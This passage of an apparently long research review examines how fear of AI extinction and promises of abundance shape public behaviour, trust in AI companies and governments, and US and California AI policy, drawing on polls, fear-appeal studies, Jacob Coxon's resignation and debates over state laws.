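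Witte calls the switch from controlling danger to controlling fear the critical point. A campaign that makes a threat sound worse without making the remedy sound better may push people past this point, so that they do less. Unconditional doom is the extreme case, because it implies that no remedy works. Conditional doom allows for one, such as a treaty, but listeners also have to believe that their own support would matter and that governments could agree on it.

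The model fits private precautions better than politics. Witte classes angry protests by people living near a nuclear reactor as a way of controlling fear, but a protest can also reduce the danger if it persuades the government to close the reactor. Someone who feels powerless alone may not feel powerless in a large campaign, so researchers who study AI should also ask about collective efficacy.

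*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 248 samples, totalling about 27,000 people. On average, frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the desired direction by 0.29 standard deviations, so a typical person who received one scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group. Messages that included a statement about efficacy had about twice the effect of those that did not (0.43 against 0.21). Fear helped a little even without such a statement, and the researchers found no circumstances in which it backfired.

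This is good evidence that frightening people about AI need not paralyse them, and it casts doubt on Witte's critical point. But many of the studies concerned health risks that individuals can reduce themselves, and a message that offers no advice differs from one that says no advice could help. The results therefore don't show how people respond when told that humanity is doomed whatever it does. The Oxford dissertation described earlier suggests that efficacy matters for AI too.

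### Gloom about the climate

Climate change resembles advanced AI more closely than most health risks do, because nobody can solve it alone. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu et al., 2024) tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One used alarming information to provoke negative emotions. Participants reported their beliefs about the climate, their support for climate policies and their willingness to share information. They could also have real trees planted by doing a tedious task with rows of numbers.

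The gloomy intervention raised willingness to share information by 12.1%, the largest effect on any of the four outcomes. But it reduced work on the tree-planting task and lowered support for climate policies among sceptics. None of the 11 interventions increased tree planting in the main results. The most effective interventions for belief and policy support raised belief by only 2.3% and policy support by only 2.6%.

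People may have planted fewer trees because they had already spent several minutes on an intervention and had less patience for another task, rather than because they despaired. ACSH's *On Climate Change, We'd Rather Share Doom and Gloom Than Plant Trees* reports that when the researchers allowed for this, some interventions increased tree planting. The gloomy material was also meant to alarm people, not to convince them that it was too late, so the experiment tested fear more than fatalism. Still, anyone who campaigns on the dangers of AI should be wary of assuming that people who share material on social media will do anything harder.

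Many young people describe the climate in fatalistic terms. Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries in 2021. They found that 56% agreed that "humanity is doomed" and 39% were hesitant to have children because of climate change. But people may agree with that statement to express distress rather than to make a prediction, and their hesitancy does not show how many children they will have. Young people had also led huge climate strikes in 2019, so those who are pessimistic about the climate are not necessarily passive.

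### Living with the expectation of doom

Most reports of people changing their lives because of AI are anecdotes. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told The Atlantic in 2025 that he was not saving for retirement. Forbes reported that year that a student had left MIT partly because she feared AI might kill her before she graduated. She had not given up, since she went to work for the Center for AI Safety. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon told the BBC that some colleagues had looked at rural property.

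In interviews for *Effects of Large Language Model–Based Offerings on the Well-Being of Students*, one participant said, "We are doomed. I am deeply despaired." Others spoke of pessimism and depression. The interviews show that some people feel this way, but not how common the feeling is or whether AI caused it.

A fairly high estimate of the risk gives little reason to stop saving. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. If the risk were exactly 10% in each decade, the chance of surviving three decades would be

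0.9³ ≈ 0.73,

so a 35-year-old would still probably need a pension. At 50% per decade the chance would be 0.125, and a pension would look much less useful. Optimists might also save less, if they expect AI to make everybody rich. A fall in saving would therefore not prove that people expect doom, and people who go on saving may still take the risk seriously.

Economists have studied whether fear of nuclear war changes how much people save. In 1986 Joel Slemrod reported that Americans had saved less in periods when the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of nuclear danger, stood closer to midnight. This is a correlation in national figures, and other economic changes could explain it. No comparable study appears to show whether fear of AI changes how much people save, how long they study or how many children they have.

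Questionnaires on AI and anxiety have trouble separating cause from effect. Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues (2024), in *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)*, surveyed people in Saudi Arabia once, through an online form. A single survey cannot show whether ideas about AI made people anxious or anxious people found such ideas more convincing. The second explanation is plausible, since Hedrih (2026), in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, describes an online study in which people who were less lonely and less neurotic had more favourable views of AI's large-scale impact.

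### Despair among AI safety researchers

The best-known expression of despair in AI safety is Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" post of April 2022. He measured dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, so every doubling of the odds adds one "bit" of dignity. Raising the chance of survival from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 adds about one bit, and so does raising it from one third to one half. On this measure, someone who fully expects to fail can still judge one piece of work to be much better than another.

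Yudkowsky also thought that this attitude would protect researchers from wishful thinking. A researcher may decide that a plan is hopeless unless some unlikely assumption is true, and then make that assumption. If the plan relies on three independent assumptions that each have a 10% chance of being true, there is only a 0.1% chance that all three are true.

Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI security, replied within days in a post called "Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs". In card games, an out is a card that would still let a losing player win. Ladish worried that talk of dying would lead people to give up, and wanted them to look for ways they could still succeed. He and Yudkowsky agreed that researchers should keep working, and disagreed mainly about which attitude would help them do it well.

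Other researchers disputed the forecast itself. In June 2022 Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, answered a longer list of Yudkowsky's reasons for pessimism. He agreed that AI could well cause a catastrophe, but thought Yudkowsky was far too confident and underestimated what researchers could learn along the way.

These posts show how a few prominent people argued about despair, but not how common it is in the field. Even a survey of working researchers could underestimate it, because those who lost hope may have left. Yudkowsky did not give up and went on to campaign for a ban.

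### People who push back

SmarterArticles argues that fear of extinction has hardly changed what people do. It cites an October 2025 survey in which 53% of Americans said AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, about twice the share that The Argument found with a different question. It contrasts this with a march of about 300 people past the London offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The organisers called it the largest protest ever specifically about AI safety.

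SmarterArticles says that belief rose and behaviour did not, which suggests that people ignored the warnings of September. The march's small turnout of three hundred cannot show this, because the march took place in February 2026. People may also have stayed away for reasons other than disbelief, such as doubting that one more marcher would make a difference or never having heard about the march.

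Far more people resist AI in small ways, such as using a chatbot less, which is much easier than joining a campaign. Among British adults in the King's College London survey, the most common reasons for limiting AI use were concern about privacy and security (29%) and a preference for working as they already did (22%). Few of these reasons have much to do with extinction. Generation Z adults used AI more regularly than older generations but were also more likely to limit it, so a lack of skill does not explain their caution.

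In *Down with AI doom*, Kate Devlin (2026), who co-wrote the King's report, thinks that powerlessness can lead to resistance as well as resignation. She says that people resent having no say in a technology that companies use on them, and points to lawsuits over copyright, marches against data centres and tens of thousands of letters to members of Parliament. Euronews (2026) mentions another campaign, QuitGPT, in its report on a separate King's survey of more than 4,500 people. Seven in ten of them worried about the economic effects of losing jobs to AI.

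Opposition to data centres is the clearest case of people doing something that takes effort. The research project Data Center Watch counted $64 billion of American projects that local opposition helped block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025. Witte's model helps explain why residents act. The threat is near their homes, they know which council will vote and when, and they can attend and speak.

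Residents who oppose data centres mostly object to their water and electricity use, noise and cost, so their campaigns are weak evidence of whether fear of extinction makes people act. But the campaigns show that years of being told AI is inevitable have not persuaded everyone to give up. The campaigns' power is limited. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre after residents protested about water, but the developer went on with the project outside the city's control.

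Local victories may still affect what people elsewhere think is possible. Laurin and colleagues speculated that citizens put up with a regime that seems permanent, and become angry once they learn that similar regimes have fallen. If people respond to AI in the same way, news of a cancelled data centre could encourage another town to object to one, even if the company builds somewhere else.

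## How do these stories affect trust in AI companies and governments?

Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies and doubt that their government can regulate AI. Much of this distrust is older than the warnings of September 2026, and nobody has measured how much of it comes from public claims about AI's future.

"Trust in AI" can mean trust in the systems, in the people who build them or in the people who regulate them, and one message can affect each differently. If a company announces that its new model is too dangerous to release, one reader may conclude that the model is powerful and the company careful. Another may agree that the model is powerful but think the company was reckless to build it. A third may doubt the government's oversight because it learned about the model from a press release. In 1995 the management researchers Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman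 argued that people base trust on someone's ability, goodwill and integrity. A warning of extinction can make a company look more capable while raising doubts about its goodwill.

### Few people trust the builders or the regulators

In a February 2026 poll by YouGov (2026), 35% of Americans trusted AI at least a fair amount, and 58% trusted it little or not at all. Trust in the leaders of AI companies was also low in September, when 24% of respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll had a lot or some trust in them and 74% had little or none. Only 3% chose "a lot", while 45% chose "none at all".

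People have little trust in politicians on AI either. In AP-NORC's late September poll, 31% approved of how President Trump was dealing with AI (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*) and 67% disapproved (Ortutay and Sanders). When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. In an April Fox News poll, 51% of voters picked the Democrats and 46% the Republicans. Only about 3% gave any other answer, so many people who trust neither party probably picked the one they distrust less.

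Confidence in regulators depends heavily on who is in power. Gottfried and colleagues compared Pew surveys from August 2024, when Joe Biden was president, and February 2026, when Donald Trump was.

| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
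| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

Republicans became more confident in the government and Democrats became much less confident. Most of this change probably came soon after Trump took office. Mahoning Matters, a local news site in Ohio, reports a Pew survey from March 2025 in which 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had some or a lot of trust in the United States to regulate AI. That survey's wording was different, but Republicans already had more trust than Democrats, a reversal of the earlier pattern.

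Pew found that 59% of people lacked confidence in companies in both years. The overall figure stayed the same because Republicans and Democrats moved apart and the changes cancelled out. They may have moved apart because technology executives had grown closer to Trump between the two surveys, but Pew did not ask people for their reasons.

### Experts like AI more, but many distrust the same institutions

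*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts from the second half of 2024. The experts came from among the authors and presenters at 21 conferences.

| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| Think AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 76% | 24% |
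| Are extremely or very concerned about AI eliminating jobs | 25% | 56% |
| Have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI | 53% | 62% |
| Have little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

The two groups disagree sharply about AI but only slightly about the institutions in charge of it, so ignorance of the technology cannot be the main reason people distrust AI companies. People can also be enthusiastic about AI while being wary of those who sell it.

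Among experts who work for companies, 39% lacked confidence in companies, compared with 60% of experts at universities. The two groups had about the same confidence in the government, so company experts are not simply more trusting in general. They may know more about the precautions their employers take, or they may be reluctant to think badly of their employers.

The gap in optimism between experts and the public doesn't show how much the public gets wrong, because people who have built careers on AI have good reason to expect to benefit from it, and the survey covers only the experts who replied. But the public may be too relaxed about some risks. *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 62% of experts expected AI to reduce the number of jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. Experts were also more likely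 to think AI would drive people around better than human drivers do (51%, compared with 19% of the public).

### Are warnings of extinction a form of marketing?

A company that builds advanced AI while warning that the technology could cause human extinction is hard to trust. Listeners may conclude that the company is reckless for continuing, or that it does not believe its own warnings.

The second suspicion draws on the idea of "criti-hype", a word the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined in 2021 for criticism that accepts an industry's boasts and turns them into fears. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, connects it with the writer Cory Doctorow's remarks about Meta's supposed "mind-control ray". Someone who attacks Meta for controlling minds repeats the claim that attracts its investors, that its technology is amazingly good at making people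 buy things. Vinsel was criticising the industry's critics, but others now make a similar charge against AI companies that issue the warnings themselves.

According to a Scroll.in review of their 2025 book *The AI Con*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that people who promise paradise and people who predict extinction share an almost religious faith in AI, and that the dispute between the two groups dominates debate while technology companies keep control of the technology's development. In an interview with KQED, Bender and Hanna urged people to question the idea that AI is inevitable.

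In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour applies the argument to the September warnings. He argues that insiders who talk of extinction are really saying that their work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. Serazio's *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) makes the weaker claim that such warnings can double as a sales pitch, which could be true even if everyone who gives them is sincere.

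In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) rejects three versions of the charge that companies promote AI safety out of self-interest. In these versions, companies want to advertise how powerful their products are, distract people from present harms, or get governments to ban smaller competitors.

He first argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or higher. This is good evidence that the companies did not invent the fear, but it does not explain why they publicise it.

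Alexander's second reason is that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. Sam Altman, for example, wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He co-founded OpenAI that December, so he cannot have made up the danger to sell its chatbot. But a sincere belief can still benefit a company, and OpenAI's founders attracted staff and donors partly by promising to develop AI safely.

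His third reason is that such a plot would be very foolish, because telling people that a product may kill them invites regulation and frightens customers. This argument is weaker, since audiences can interpret the same warning differently. Investors, for example, may take it as a sign that the product is powerful, even if voters see the danger.

Warnings are cheap, so what companies do is better evidence of sincerity than what they say. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a company's warnings are sincere. If an insincere company would issue the same warnings, hearing them should not change your mind. Now suppose the company delays a product, and that a sincere company would do this with a probability of 0.6 and an insincere one with a probability of 0.2. The chance that the company is sincere rises to

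(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75.

These numbers are invented, but they show why Anthropic's training delay is stronger evidence about its motives than another essay would be. A call for industry-wide rules is weaker evidence than a delay that disadvantages only the company, because a leading company might gain from rules that hurt its rivals more.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The charge that warnings about AI are marketing is much less convincing when the warnings come from people who have left the industry. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned in 2024 and said the company had put products ahead of safety. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI the same year and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he expected to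 lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped its threat to take the shares away.

Jacob Coxon reached far more people than Leike. Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. On 8 September 2026 he announced in seven posts on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that both companies were racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Two days later, Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that 100 million people had seen the posts. paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, counted 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as Leike's resignation. One person can account for several views, so the number of readers was probably smaller.

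Coxon's argument was narrower than the headlines suggested. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. Researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also objected to private companies deciding on their own whether to continue.

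Coxon's former colleagues largely agreed with him. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger wrote that Coxon was right and that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Such frankness may make people trust the company's honesty more and its ability to handle the danger less. It can also make them angrier that the company is continuing. paddo notes that after agreeing with Coxon, who had resigned, Amodei published a plan to keep building. Stanciuc is more sympathetic and sees a trap rather than hypocrisy, because everyone involved seems to believe in the danger and nobody believes they can stop alone.

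The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Anthropic called in early June for development to slow down or stop temporarily, and that Altman said in July that developers might need to slow down. Amodei's essay calling for slower development came four days after the resignation, so sceptics could dismiss it as damage control. The resignation may have affected the essay's timing, but it did not prompt the idea.

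Anthropic's own record gives people a better reason for doubt. *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that the company had dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks. Readers who remember that pledge have some reason to discount the similar promise in Amodei's November essay.

Commentators disagreed completely about what was wrong with the warnings:

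- Trump told reporters that "very negative forces" were raising fears about things that would not happen.
- Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, thought that anxiety about AI was rational but called the public conversation after Coxon's resignation absurd and irresponsible.
- Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, thought Amodei had not gone far enough, and pointed to his admission that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models.
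- Shultz (2026), in *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren’t Serious About Slowing Down*, had already doubted the industry's intentions two days before Amodei's essay appeared.
- Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, considered the agreement between rivals remarkable but wondered whether it was really a turning point.

We can't tell how the public reacted from a few columnists and a president, or from the available polls. In February, 59% of respondents lacked confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, and in late September, 74% distrusted the leaders of AI companies. We can't attribute the difference to September's news, because the questions were different and the results might have differed even if nobody's opinion had changed.

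### Promises of a better future

Optimistic promises can damage trust if they fail, or if they come true mainly for other people. Surveys show the second problem. AI experts were three times as likely as the public to expect to benefit personally. Pew's June 2026 survey found that 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, while 5% expected more. An executive who promises abundance to people who expect to lose their jobs will probably seem out of touch.

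In *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image*, Tangermann (2026) argues that the industry had an attractive story to tell about ending drudgery but spoiled it with fearmongering and out-of-touch outbursts. He concludes from Pew's figures that the more people see of AI, the less they trust it, but those figures measure concern and excitement, not trust. Frequent users are also more hopeful than non-users. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a positive effect on the country and 29% a negative one. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 9% expected a positive effect and 54% a negative one. But people may use AI because they already like it, rather than come to like it by using it.

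AI companies have kept some of their practical promises. Pew found that the share of Americans using chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026. In the 2026 survey, 30% of all adults, or about six in ten chatbot users (30/49), said chatbots helped their productivity, while 5% of all adults said chatbots hurt it. Yet overall confidence in the companies did not change. Useful products have evidently not been enough to win the public's trust, although confidence might have fallen without them.

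In the Annenberg figures, heavy users are more hopeful than non-users about AI in general but just as pessimistic about privacy, where 69% of heavy users and 68% of non-users expected a negative effect. This may be because people who find a chatbot helpful learn very little from using it about what the company does with their data. Among heavy users, 63% also thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

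There is also little direct evidence about how broken promises affect trust, and nobody appears to have surveyed the same people before and after a well-known promise about AI failed. The closest evidence comes from a 2006 laboratory experiment by Maurice Schweitzer, John Hershey and Eric Bradlow, in which people decided how much money to entrust to a partner. After the partner let them down, a run of trustworthy behaviour could restore trust, and a promise to change sped up the recovery. If the partner had also deceived them, trust never fully recovered. A game between strangers is very different from public opinion about a company, but the result suggests that a missed forecast does less lasting damage than a promise people believe was dishonest. It may matter, then, whether people see Anthropic's withdrawn pledge as a change of mind or a deception.

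### What else could cause the distrust?

Even if people distrust AI companies more after years of dramatic claims, the claims may not be the reason. Politics, data centres, jobs and harm to children could also reduce trust.

Politics is the best-supported of these explanations for distrust of the government. Supporters of both parties heard many of the same claims about AI between 2024 and 2026, but their confidence moved in opposite directions after the presidency changed hands. Overall distrust has changed much less. Fox News reports that 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, a share that had been largely stable since 2023.

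Between the Annenberg Public Policy Center's two surveys in 2026, opposition to new local data centres rose from 39% to 54% among Republicans and from 57% to 69% among Democrats, so party loyalty cannot explain the increase. Dissatisfaction with the government's record on AI did not clearly grow. The share of respondents who said it had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65% to 68%, which is within the margin of error.

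Fear for one's own job is also a limited explanation for distrust. In the February and March survey, 44% of people aged 30 to 49 were worried that AI would cost them their job or some of their hours, compared with 8% of those aged 65 and over, most of whom were not working. But the older group was more likely to think the government had done too little to regulate AI (73%, compared with 57% of the younger group). Older people may still worry about their children's jobs, and people can want more regulation without distrusting anyone in particular.

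Harm to children is harder to separate from the other causes because so many people worry about it. In the summer survey, 61% of respondents expected AI to make children less safe online, including majorities of both parties and every age group.

An experiment could help settle how much the claims themselves matter. Researchers could show people the same extinction warning, attributed to a serving chief executive, an employee who has just resigned, or a university scientist. Some readers would also learn that the speaker had given up something valuable. A control group would read neutral news about AI. The researchers would then ask separately about trust in AI systems, companies and the government, and repeat the questions a month later. If people discount warnings from anyone with something to sell, the chief executive's warning should persuade them less than the scientist's, and evidence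 of a sacrifice should narrow the gap. The closest existing result, Hou and colleagues' finding about confidence in safety testing, came from a study without a control group.

Coxon's resignation also offers a natural test of whether a warning can lower trust. He posted on the evening of 8 September, and Amodei's essay appeared on 12 September. Jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots cannot have changed much in those few days. If a pollster was interviewing randomly chosen people throughout that week, a sudden fall in trust on 9 September would be good evidence that Coxon's warning caused it.

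## How do these stories affect law and policy?

Politicians often cite these stories when they explain decisions about AI, but it is hard to show that the stories caused the decisions, because lobbying, party politics and security scares could usually explain them too. Governments have also regulated the same technology in quite different ways, which counts against the idea that AI determines how a society responds to it.

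### What senators heard

The closest evidence comes from Rachel Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, which examines six "Oversight of AI" hearings held by a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach found three themes that industry witnesses put forward and senators repeated: AI would bring tremendous benefits, its development was unavoidable, and American companies had to lead it to protect American values.

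The subcommittee's chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal, argued against a pause at the second hearing. "I don't think it's going to happen," he said, and compared AI to a gold rush with no rules and few law enforcers. Two of the three witnesses that day, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed the 2023 open letter asking for a pause. Leach concludes that Blumenthal gave up on slowing AI or meaningfully shaping it because he believed its advance was inevitable.

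Senator Blumenthal's words support a weaker conclusion. He predicted that people would not pause AI development, and he complained that the gold rush had no rules, which senators can help write. About six weeks later, he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed an independent body that would license the most advanced models. Congress never passed the proposal, but it shows that Blumenthal supported another way of controlling AI after rejecting a pause.

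The study also has limits as evidence of how typical these views were. Leach gives examples of each theme instead of counts, so readers cannot tell how many witnesses called AI unavoidable or how many disagreed. The study lists only eight of the 21 witnesses as purely from the technology industry, and another three as combining industry with academic or ethics research, although Leach describes the participants as overwhelmingly from that industry.

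### Did the premise cause the conclusion?

According to Leach, senators got the idea that AI is unstoppable from industry witnesses. The dates of the best-known example don't fit that account. Senator Cory Booker said there was "no way to put this genie in the bottle" at the first hearing, in May 2023. William Dally made the genie remark quoted earlier at the third hearing, four months later. Booker may have picked up the idea from the industry elsewhere, but not from Dally's testimony.

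People who describe AI as nearly unstoppable also disagree about what to do. Russell told the senators that artificial general intelligence could be worth $14 quadrillion, "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward", but he had also asked for a pause. Amodei called even a substantial slowdown untenable in January 2026, but in June he proposed letting the government block the release of dangerous models. Someone who is sure that AI will arrive can still care who may build it, what tests it must pass first and who pays for any damage it causes.

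Congress might have done nothing about AI whatever its members believed. Lawmakers have failed for years to pass even narrow rules for technology companies, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). They have also never passed a general privacy law, although few people say that such a law is impossible. Because inaction is so common, Congress's inaction on AI is weak evidence about whether claims that AI is inevitable influence lawmakers.

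The premise was probably at least partly a justification for Blumenthal. It let him set aside an awkward proposal without arguing that a pause would be bad. Researchers could learn more by interviewing senators' staff, or by checking whether senators who came to see AI as unstoppable later stopped supporting bills that would slow it.

### Trump and the race with China

In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan called *Winning the Race*. It recommended that agencies remove rules that hold AI back and that they help companies build data centres. The plan changed no law, but the same day Trump signed three executive orders that bound federal agencies, including one to speed up permits for data centres. The plan also recommended research into how to understand and control AI systems, so officials can describe AI as a race and still support some safety work.

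Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials and banks with its ability to find security holes in software, and the Trump administration drafted an executive order on vetting the most powerful models. In May 2026, Trump called off the signing hours before the ceremony, citing the race with China. He said the United States was leading and he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*).

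Trump may have had other reasons for not signing the AI executive order. A week earlier, Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) had reported that officials disagreed and were short of time before his summit with Xi Jinping. The headline of Kahn (2026), *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, gives another explanation. The billionaires may well have used the argument about China, in which case lobbying and race rhetoric worked together. But the order was hardly a threat to America's lead. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute thought that a light review focused on national security would probably not slow the leading American companies much, according to The Star's *Trump scraps signing AI executive order to keep 'lead' over China* (2026).

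In June Trump signed a new version of the order. It set up a voluntary system in which developers share advanced models with the government for up to 30 days before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to The Standard's *As Trump cheerleads for AI some in MAGA world fret*. Even if the argument about China caused the whole change, it only delayed the order by a few weeks and shortened a voluntary review by 60 days.

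That same month, the administration interfered with a leading American company far more than the order would have. It forced Anthropic to cut off access to one of its most advanced models (Axios, *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026), which Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026) identifies as Mythos 5. Amazon, which owns part of Anthropic, had reported that users might be able to get around the model's safeguards, according to Quartz (2026). The administration therefore did not always put the race first, although its directive only restricted access to a finished model and did not stop Anthropic from training the next one.

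In September, the day after Amodei called for slower development, Trump again described AI as a race, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI wins", AsiaOne reports. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, wanted some guardrails but did not want to lose America's edge over China. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, wanted Congress to act to slow development. Neither specified any measures. Trump and his allies also dismissed the warnings as overblown or self-serving, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). That is a reason to oppose a slowdown even without competition from China.

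In December 2025 Trump said he would let NVIDIA sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. A president mainly concerned with staying ahead of China would presumably withhold advanced chips, but supporters of such sales argue that selling them keeps Chinese companies dependent on American technology. If they are right, the aim of beating China can justify either policy and does little to explain which one a president will choose.

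Companies also talk about China in ways that suit their business. OpenAI and Anthropic, which keep their models' weights private, have warned about cheaper Chinese models that anyone can download. The chief executive of NVIDIA, which sells chips to people who run either kind of model, has called Chinese models "excellent" and said that American companies should not be afraid to use them, according to Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026).

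Race rhetoric therefore seems to better explain how Trump defended his decisions than why he made them. It could still do damage abroad because, as in the stag hunt described earlier, a leader who says that the winner takes everything gives rivals a reason to expect no restraint.

### The attempt to override state laws

Advocates of rapid development also want to stop states from regulating AI. The White House has said that state laws could curb growth. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, makes a similar argument about regulation in general, saying in *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment* that an AI "safety" mindset could put trillions of dollars of investment at risk.

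These arguments have not been enough to persuade Congress. In May 2025 the House voted to bar states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but in July the Senate removed the measure by 99 to 1. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can direct federal lawyers, but it cannot repeal a state law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has contested every federal attempt since then to limit state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

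Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI law in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case (AI Law Wiki, *News May 07 2026*, 2026). In its complaint, xAI (2026) praised AI for speeding up science but also warned that whoever controls the dominant models could quietly change what people accept as true. The company is also challenging a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. That case is about the right to free speech, so the legal question does not depend on whether AI is inevitable. A victory for xAI could endanger transparency laws across the country, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*.

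In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill that drew on both optimism and fear. It would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and in return would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

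### How warnings of catastrophe entered legislation

In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning from the Center for AI Safety about the "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) give this as an example of fear of catastrophe reaching policymakers. Another is SB 1047, a California bill that the same centre helped to draft. The bill was meant to prevent catastrophic harm from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

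California's legislature passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a risky setting. He did not dispute that AI could be dangerous, and a year later he signed a milder law, SB 53.

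| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Vetoed | In force since January 2026 |
| Main duties of the largest developers | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, be able to shut a model down, pay for yearly outside audits | Publish a safety plan and follow it, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers |
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk of catastrophic harm is unreasonable | Allowed, but the developer must publish its assessment of the risk |
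| Penalty | Up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training for a first violation that causes serious harm | Up to $1 million per violation |

California's vetoed AI bill and the law that followed it both contain warnings of catastrophe, but the law leaves out most of the bill's strict duties. *The Stories We Govern By* associated fear of extinction with demands for centralised control. California legislators started from that fear, but the law they passed mainly requires disclosure.

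New York and Illinois have since passed their own transparency laws. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic had supported all three states' laws because it was too early to know which risks would appear and how to test for them. He now wants rules like those for aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test each large model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. Congress has not passed such a law.

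Bareis and colleagues also argue that Vice President JD Vance's ties to the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped make existential risk central to American policymaking. This seems mistaken, because Andreessen calls the risk imaginary and Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety".

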